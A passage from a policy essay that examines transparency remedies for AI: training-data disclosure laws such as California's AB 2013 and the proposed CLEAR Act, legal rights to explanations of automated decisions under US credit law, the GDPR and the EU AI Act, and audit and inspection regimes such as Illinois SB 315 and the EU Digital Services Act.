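A high-level summary might tell a novelist that the data include books, that some are under copyright and that the company licensed some of its datasets. The collection dates could be more useful. If the company stopped collecting data in 2023 and her book came out later, she can rule it out, provided that the summary is accurate. If the summary names a particular collection of books, she can look for her title there. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly suggests that an illustrator could use a summary to find a dataset and a collection period to check. Without dates or dataset names, the novelist learns only that the company may have used her book.

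With a membership query, she could submit passages from the book and get a yes or a no. The answer would depend on what the company counted as a match. If it looked for any identical run of 30 words, a review quoting her opening paragraph could produce a yes even if the company never had the book, and a translation or a lightly reworded copy could produce a no. She would also have to trust the company, because checking its answer requires access to the data, and technical tests from outside are still unreliable. Even after a correct yes, she would need supply-chain information to learn whether the company had bought the book, licensed it or downloaded a pirated copy.

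Full access to the training data would let an author, or an expert she hired, search for her book's full text, translations and duplicates, and perhaps find where the file came from. But it would also expose other authors' books and many people's personal information. Courts can grant more controlled access, as one US court did when it let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data, but an author has to sue to get it.

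Even if she can prove the training happened, she might have no remedy. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which permits some copying without permission, US copyright law will give her no claim over the training itself.

Shen and colleagues use "specification gap" to mean the mismatch between lawmakers' goals and the disclosures they require from companies. The gap is wide for some goals and narrow for others.

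| Goal | Least information needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid products trained on personal data | Whether the data include any | Yes |
| Learn whether your own name or likeness is in the data | Membership query | No |
| Protect a particular work's copyright | Membership query | No |
| Check that the developer licensed its data | Licensing information | Partly |
| Judge whether the data represent the population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
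| Avoid products built on badly paid data work | Who did the work and for what pay | No |

Data disclosure may be the wrong tool for some goals, such as fairness. A developer can give more weight to minority views during training, so a model trained on lopsided data can still be fair. Balanced data also don't guarantee a fair model.

### The CLEAR Act

A bill in the US Senate would come much closer to answering the novelist's question. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act*, or CLEAR Act, in February 2026. Anyone who used a dataset to train or release a generative model would have to send the US Register of Copyrights a notice with "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the dataset. The Register would put every notice in a public online database. If the notices listed works by title, an author could look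 up her own book without asking the company.

The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office, apart from certain works listed under a separate provision. Our novelist would have to register her book, and most bloggers and amateur photographers would probably get nothing. A company would have to submit the notice 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, including internally. For existing models, the notice would be due within 30 days of the Register's regulations, or about 13 months after enactment at the latest.

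If a company filed no notice, the copyright owner could sue. A court could order the company to pay at least $5,000 for each failure, but the money would go to the Copyright Office, and no company would pay more than $2.5 million a year. If courts counted each missing work as a separate failure, 500 missing works would be enough to reach that cap, and further omissions would add nothing to that year's penalties. The court could also make the company pay the owner's legal fees and forbid it to use the work until it filed the notice. That order might worry a company more than the fine, because developers have no reliable way to remove one book from a finished model. But the company could end the order by filing the notice, and the bill doesn't require it to obtain a licence.

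More than 25 creators' groups endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026). As of April 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

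### The dispute in the UK Parliament

Britain has debated a similar duty but has not adopted one. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the government used its Commons majority to remove it. The Lords and the government finally agreed on a compromise that required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). An economic impact assessment was due at the same time.

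The government published both on 18 March 2026. It dropped its preference for letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation opposed that plan, and most wanted developers to disclose their sources, although many used template letters. Technology companies also supported transparency, but wanted high-level commitments led by industry. The government agreed that disclosure could help copyright owners, but proposed to develop best practice and watch other countries before deciding whether to legislate.

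Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, called for training data to be disclosed in enough detail for creators to identify their own works, and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. On 27 August the government replied that it was still considering what information would be useful and what developers could reasonably provide. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked a minister by letter which department was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the government would publish its review of transparency and creators' control over their work. Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

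### Cost, scale and the fear of lawsuits

Developers object that identifying the works would be slow and expensive. PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026) reports their concern about the cost of finding tens of millions of works in training datasets. At one minute each, identifying ten million works would take about 80 people a year. Software could do much of this, but it would need reliable records to match against. Another California bill would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) opposes it, arguing that the necessary information often doesn't exist.

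This objection is strong against a duty to list everything, but weaker against the other options. Four small developers completed the EU's form, so a summary cannot be very costly, although some had simpler data to describe. Bria, for instance, said it trained only on licensed material. Membership queries would avoid the need to trace owners, because the author would bring the text and the company would only have to search for it. Shen and colleagues warn that such queries would still be expensive and might expose trade secrets, and they call for research into compact indexes that could make the searches cheaper.

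Developers also fear that disclosure will attract lawsuits. Copyright owners want disclosure partly so that they can sue, and a company's fear of being sued is a poor reason to keep the evidence from them. But that fear can make a disclosure law less effective. A company that admits to using a pirated library may face a large copyright claim, while one that posts a vague summary in California risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that some developers may rationally choose to break the disclosure law.

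AB 2013 makes that choice easier because it assigns no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law. Private claimants would have to show that they lost money because the company failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that the company used their work. The EU's fines are large enough to change a company's choice.

Someone also has to check that the disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for weak compliance and weak checking, and cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The agency employs many scientists, but few government bodies have staff who could check a developer's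 account of its training data.

Their last concern, the "impact gap", is that accurate disclosures may change nothing. Consumers may not understand them, or may have no better product to switch to if every good chatbot was trained on copyrighted books. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing anything that might be true. When American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for reporting too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material carries little risk for the company and tells readers little. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers design disclosures for journalists, researchers and litigants, who can interpret them. The novelist has less need of their help or of pressure from other consumers. If the law gave her reliable confirmation that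 her work was used and a right to payment, she could pursue a claim through a lawyer.

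## The case for giving people reasons for automated decisions

A bank that turns down a loan application holds nearly all the evidence of how it decided. If the applicant doesn't know the reason, she can't tell whether the bank confused her with someone else, illegally discriminated against her or fairly judged her a bad risk. She may have a right to challenge the decision, but she has no evidence to support a challenge. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation on roughly this ground in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need to understand how institutions make decisions about them so that they can plan their lives and argue their own case when an institution gets something wrong.

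Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, praises Vredenburgh's argument but starts from power. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot shape yours. Software can give a few people a great deal of this power. US courts use a program called COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling its engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Previously, anyone seeking that influence had to go through legislatures and courts.

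Lazar thinks such power needs justifying even when a private company holds it and uses it well. He argues that whoever governs others must also follow proper rules and have the right to govern, which comes from the community's consent. But a community can't hold an institution to its rules, or withdraw its consent, if it can't find out how the institution behaves. When opaque software makes the decisions, the community can find out only if the institution can explain them.

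Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. One of them then orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable can't prove the appointment, so you have no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

Lazar therefore holds that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they rejected. Someone whom a bank rightly refused may have no complaint, but the public still does if nobody can check how the bank decides. An institution need not explain every decision, as long as it can do so when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. For some purposes, an explanation of the system as a whole is enough. His argument therefore strongly supports explanations for regulators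 and the public, but justifying a letter to every applicant also requires Vredenburgh's argument. It also applies better to a credit bureau whose scores most lenders rely on than to one lender among fifty, because the bureau comes much closer to governing people.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a more practical case. He uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe an institution exercises its power rightfully, and cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. When nobody can explain an individual output, he suggests published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have decisions reviewed. The weakness is that a convincing false reason might win acceptance just as well as a true one. Lazar avoids this problem by requiring justified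 understanding rather than just the feeling of having understood.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an "adverse-action notice", generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. They cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet their internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

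Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, often from a standard list. One reason on the list is that the applicant's credit card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. The statute itself requires specific reasons, so a regulator can't abolish the duty by withdrawing guidance. The statute makes no exception for lenders with complicated models.

The notices show that a duty to give reasons can work across a national credit market, but they give little detail. An applicant who learns that her balances are too high still doesn't know by how much, or whether paying them down would have changed the result. The Act also covers only credit, so it doesn't help job applicants screened out by an employer's software.

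### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

European law covers more kinds of decision, but for years scholars disagreed about whether it gave people a right to reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company or public body bases "solely" on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When the article allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

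In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. The phrase about obtaining "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it out. Wachter and her colleagues thought Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decision about anyone. They also pointed out that a company might avoid Article 22 by giving a human a minor part in the process.

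Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with this reading of Article 15. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. The EU's highest court later reasoned in much the same way.

### The €10 phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the law, and that decision became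 final. The company still told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision.

CK then sued to have the decision enforced. The court appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law required.

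In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The court reasoned that a person must understand the reasons for a decision before she can contest it, so her rights under Article 22 would be incomplete without an explanation. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding text. Wachter and her colleagues were right that Article 22 does not itself grant the right, but the ruling settles the practical question against them.

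However complex its system is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in terms that are easy to understand. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because few people could follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is less than the expert wanted. It is probably more useful to most applicants, but it gives CK fewer ways to check whether the company is telling the truth.

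The ruling lets regulators and courts do some of that checking. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret, but the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Taking this decision away from companies matters because, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, a decision-maker can invoke trade secrets to hide choices that serve its own interests at the public's expense.

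The word "solely" still limits the right, though less than it once did. The mobile operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK a phone contract. But in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq reports. A bank can't avoid the GDPR merely by having an employee sign refusals that simply follow the score.

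### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right for people whose cases a human decides with help from AI. Under the official text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software for judging creditworthiness, sorting job applications and assessing benefit claims, except those for critical infrastructure.

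If a caseworker considers an AI system's assessment before refusing a benefit, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could. France has given people a similar right against its public bodies since 2016. On request, the body must disclose the data used and, where appropriate, the weight of each factor in the person's case, even if the algorithm only assisted the decision.

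*AI Act*, a timeline by European Parliament Research, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which most of the Act applies. The 2026 amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, postponed parts of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list. The amendments also exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless their designs later change significantly.

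Read literally, these provisions let almost nobody use Article 86 before December 2027, and some people will have to wait longer. According to the preamble published on EUR-Lex, the exemption covers a type of system, so a company can keep selling new copies of an old system under it. A bank that adopted such a system and never significantly redesigned it might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

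Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling strengthens that argument because it widened the range of decisions the GDPR covers, leaving fewer for Article 86. For now, someone refused credit by a European lender is better off relying on the GDPR.

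### Two true explanations of one refusal

Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR created a right to explanation, but they went on to propose a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), written with Chris Russell, they suggest telling the applicant what would have had to be different for her to succeed. The EU judges later suggested something similar for CK.

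Suppose a lender uses the formula below, with income and debt in thousands of euros, and accepts any score of at least 0.50.

score = 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt

An applicant earns €40,000 and owes €12,000. Her score is 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44, which is 0.06 below the cutoff, so the lender refuses her. Each €1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score and each €1,000 of debt subtracts 0.03, so €3,000 more income or €2,000 less debt would have been enough.

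| Application | Income | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 40 | 12 | 0.44 | Refused |
| Higher income | 43 | 12 | 0.50 | Accepted |
| Lower debt | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | Accepted |
| Some of each | 41.5 | 11 | 0.50 | Accepted |

The lender could find these answers by changing the application and running it again, without looking inside the formula. The same method works on a neural network. The answers are true of the model by construction, whereas methods that divide responsibility for an output among the inputs can be inaccurate.

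But the lender has to choose which answer to give. Wachter and her colleagues recommend the smallest change that would have altered the result, and "smallest" depends on the measure. In euros, the change in debt is smaller. They suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and debts by €4,000, the income change comes to €3,000/€10,000 = 0.3 and the debt change to €2,000/€4,000 = 0.5, so the lender would tell her about income. If debts vary by €8,000 instead, the debt change falls to 0.25 and the lender would tell her about debt, even though her application and the formula are the same.

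The choice matters because she could perhaps pay off €2,000 by next year, but she can't give herself a raise. Or suppose the lender's records are wrong and she actually owes €10,000. If the lender writes that she would have passed with a debt of €10,000, she will see the mistake at once, but if it writes that she needed an income of €43,000, she may look for a better job instead. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints could choose the second letter without saying anything false.

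She could still find the error by using her separate GDPR right to see her data, but only if she thought to ask. A better rule would make the lender send her the data it used and list every change to a single factor that would have been enough to change the decision. That list would take a few lines if there were two factors, but with two hundred, somebody would have to decide which changes to leave out.

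Lenders may object that such letters teach people to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming more narrowly, as behaviour that wins someone a good result she doesn't deserve. An applicant who pays off €2,000 of debt has become a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted to measure. Hiding the debt by moving it to her brother's name would be gaming, but she could guess without a letter that lenders dislike debt.

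### The burden on the person who complains

The most serious objection to individual rights is that they leave enforcement to the person least able to manage it. CK had to go to a regulator and then sue the city when it would not enforce the order in her favour. The order was more than five years old when the EU court ruled, and her case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people would do this for a €10 phone contract, and many never learn that software was involved. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale add, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), that people harmed by an automated decision usually want it put right, and an explanation may not help. Some critics also fear that attention to explanations displaces broader disclosure.

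Supporters reply that the law can put most of the work on the company. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, asks for EU guidelines encouraging companies to send explanations unprompted. A company that refused to explain would have to say why within a short deadline. If the explanation suggested a breach of the AI Act, the consumer could complain to the national regulator instead of suing. American lenders already send notices to everyone they turn down, so sending explanations unprompted is clearly feasible.

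But BEUC expects too much of the explanations. It wants them to help consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or poor human oversight, but Article 86 covers only the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Even a much fuller explanation would have trouble showing bias. Our applicant might learn exactly why the lender refused her and still not know whether it refuses women more often than men with the same income and debt. To find that out, somebody has to compare thousands of decisions.

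## The case for inspection by auditors, regulators and researchers

An outsider with access to a lender's records can compare thousands of decisions, which a rejected loan applicant can't do. New York City already requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring software. The same argument applies to foundation models. Most people could do nothing with a model's weights, and publishing exactly how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would give others the method. Supporters of inspection therefore want qualified outsiders to examine such material in confidence and report what they find. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's new audit law as part of a shift from self-reporting by companies to independent verification.

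A great deal then depends on who the inspector works for.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Investors can't check a company's finances themselves, so an accounting firm examines the books and signs a report. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition calls for the same arrangement for AI. It argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on every report they sign, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed as a result of approving Enron's accounts.

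The example supports the opposite worry at least as well. Enron chose Andersen, paid it for consulting as well as auditing, and could have replaced it. The risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and restricted the consulting those firms could sell to the companies they audit. Investors now rely on that supervision as well as on auditors' fear of scandal.

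AI auditors also lack settled methods like those accountants have. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 390 auditing tools. They cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. Their catalogue includes 126 tools for analysing system performance, but only 13 that help auditors work with a company's private data or models. Their interviewees often struggled to get good data.

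### Illinois's yearly audit

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's public documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

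The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the law that covers safety frameworks and transparency reports. The report must explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, describe the evidence and methods, and list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

The auditor's report goes first to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask the company for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. It also exempts any unredacted reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But in an ordinary year, the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted report.

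The audit tests whether a company kept its promises, not whether its models are safe. If a company's framework commits it to checking every new model for help with biological weapons by "appropriate methods", and the company gives the model one easy quiz, the auditor may think the quiz worthless but have little basis for reporting a violation. If the company had committed to a trial with 50 novices and recruited ten, the auditor would have to report the difference, and the company would get a worse report despite having a better plan. An auditor can criticise weak internal controls, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the company should have released the model.

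California and New York only make large developers describe how they use outside evaluators.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

Europe has had a broader inspection regime, the Digital Services Act, for several years, though it was designed for online platforms. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

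Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 42 requires the company to publish the audit report and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit. The company can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators get the complete one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and reports | Compliance with the Act's duties, including those on systemic risk |
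| Who hires and pays the auditor | The developer | The platform |
| Other business between them | Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act doesn't define | No related non-audit work for a year before or after |
| Limit on repeat audits | None | Ten consecutive years |
| Who automatically gets the full report | The developer | The platform and regulators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

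For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $1.2 billion.

Article 40 also lets regulators demand data and require a company to explain how its algorithms work. It allows researchers who pass an official vetting process to obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and other qualifying researchers to collect data that is already public on the service.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against Elon Musk's social network X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark misled users, its public archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer get the data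 independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the archive and the access problems.

The fine was smaller than expected. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. The fine came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, and that delay may have mattered more than the amount. A team studying how false claims spread during an election needs the data before people vote.

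Later cases have concerned the risks themselves rather than access. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that this risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

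Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, it will suggest that yearly reports and audits accomplish little unless a regulator is prepared to investigate for itself. Article 37 required audits of Meta during much of that period, but the scams continued, and the Commission took more than two and a half years after opening its case to reach a preliminary finding.

### ChatGPT under the Act

The Digital Services Act now covers a chatbot, at least in part. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

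Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* why the designation's scope is uncertain. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, but many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to the search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Whether it does will determine how much of the product auditors have to examine.

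A broad answer would fill a gap in the American safety laws, which don't cover a model that gives worse medical advice to people over 65. The EU's list of systemic risks includes public health and fundamental rights, so OpenAI might have to assess the problem, and vetted researchers could ask for data to study it. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

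The right to collect public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than social media. Anyone can read most posts on X, but a ChatGPT answer normally appears to one person, in a conversation that may include her health problems or her employer's secrets. Researchers can ask the chatbot their own questions, but they will probably need the slower vetting process and strong privacy safeguards to learn what it tells real users.

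### Regulators who can order an experiment

Auditors and researchers usually have to work with whatever information the company has collected. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, a Georgetown Law concept paper by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, proposes letting every US agency go further. The proposal would build on the existing powers of the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to demand information and supervise companies.

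Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender refuses women more often than equally qualified men. It could start by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the women did worse, the regulator could demand the model's weights, its training data and records of other versions that the lender tested but never used. Those records might show that the lender rejected a fairer model, and internal messages could show why.

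If the lender replied that it had never studied the question, the regulator could order it to do so. Cohen and colleagues give the example of requiring a company to run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users see different versions of a product, to find out whether a design manipulates people. The power to order such studies is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a law that only requires companies to disclose what they know gives them a reason not to investigate.

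An agency could require everything needed to reproduce the training and results of systems whose mistakes could be disastrous, such as voting machines or the software that manages power grids. It could impose the same duty on a company that had cheated in an earlier audit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that storing and rerunning a very large system would take a lot of money and energy, so regulators would have to use this power selectively.

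Companies could reasonably object to handing over internal messages and untested theories about their products, especially to a government that might use them for something else. The Georgetown paper calls for safeguards to keep the information out of unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations. It also proposes a permanent board of technical experts that would help other agencies and could keep supervisors on site at the most important platforms. Without such a board, an agency might obtain a model's weights but have nobody who could examine them.

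### Inspection that stays inside government

The US government has a way to inspect leading models before their release, but the public can't see how it works. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

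Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August and did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. Officials cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

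Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and attackers could learn which models to steal. But Protect Democracy also asked who the trusted partners are and what legal authority the government relies on, and secrecy about those is much harder to justify. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. If a bank receives a powerful model a month before its competitors, the competitors may never learn that officials had a part in the decision. An arrangement meant to check the largest developers could add to the advantages of their favoured customers.

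Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order has most of what a workable system needs, but should have made participation mandatory. Mandatory participation under unpublished rules would strengthen Heath's objection.

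The inspectors' independence is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal AI safety centre, is nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff were informally reporting to the White House. Confidential inspection can still prevent harm if officials persuade a company to fix a dangerous flaw. But the public cannot tell whether they did so, or whether they treated a politically friendly company more gently.

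### Who approves and pays the auditors

Illinois lets the developer decide who is qualified, as long as the auditor has "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier-model safety. Other states are considering whether to make that judgement themselves. The Transparency Coalition reports that California passed two laws in 2026, one to develop standards for auditors and another to create a state register and bar anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia told a commission to study licensing. Cohen and colleagues propose a federal board to oversee auditors, much like the one Congress created after Enron.

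Accreditation would stop a company from hiring an unqualified, compliant auditor. It could also give the industry influence over its own inspectors, because California's standards will come from working groups of interested parties and many people with relevant experience have worked for the large developers. The registration rule also needs careful limits, because if "audit" were defined broadly, the rule might stop a university team from testing a chatbot on its own initiative.

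Payment is the harder problem. Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Market concentration makes the threat of being replaced more serious than in accounting. Thousands of listed companies need financial audits, so a firm that loses one client can find others. If only eight developers needed frontier audits, an auditor that offended one would lose an eighth of its possible customers, and the other seven would probably hear about it.

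A regulator could choose the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on the industry. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the EU charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee, so neither would need a new way to collect the money. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well. The auditor might then try to please the regulator, but that seems better than trying to please the company it is examining.

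Some companies prefer to have their own staff do the auditing. Ojewale and colleagues note that internal auditors get better access and cooperation than outsiders, but that internal audits can produce false reassurance, or "audit washing". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues more broadly that audits can entrench the industry's power.

### What inspectors may say, and who protects them

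An auditor who finds something alarming may not be free to tell anyone. Under the Illinois Act, the developer can impose confidentiality requirements and is the one who publishes the report. If the auditor believes the company has redacted a serious danger by calling it a trade secret, the Act gives her no clear right to object in public. Its whistleblower protections are for employees who handle safety risks, and may not cover someone from an outside firm. A simple improvement would be to let auditors send the full report to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions.

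Independent researchers can publish what they like, but the company can stop them from finding anything. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a crime may break its terms of service and lose her account, and she may fear a lawsuit. The EU gives qualifying researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms, and the X case shows that the Commission will enforce it. Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding companies to evade or discourage outside testing. They also propose a public research institute to arrange access to private data and manage the privacy and security risks.

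The usual proposal for the United States is a "safe harbour", a law protecting researchers who test systems in good faith and report dangers responsibly. Companies can fairly reply that a criminal trying to get past a model's safeguards looks much like a researcher doing the same. Vetting would help to tell them apart, but it takes time and gives somebody the power to turn researchers away. A safe harbour could avoid some of that delay by protecting unvetted researchers who use their own accounts, keep records of their tests and tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Researchers would still need approval to see internal data, because a mistake there could expose other people's conversations.

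## The case that transparency is too weak a remedy for corporate power

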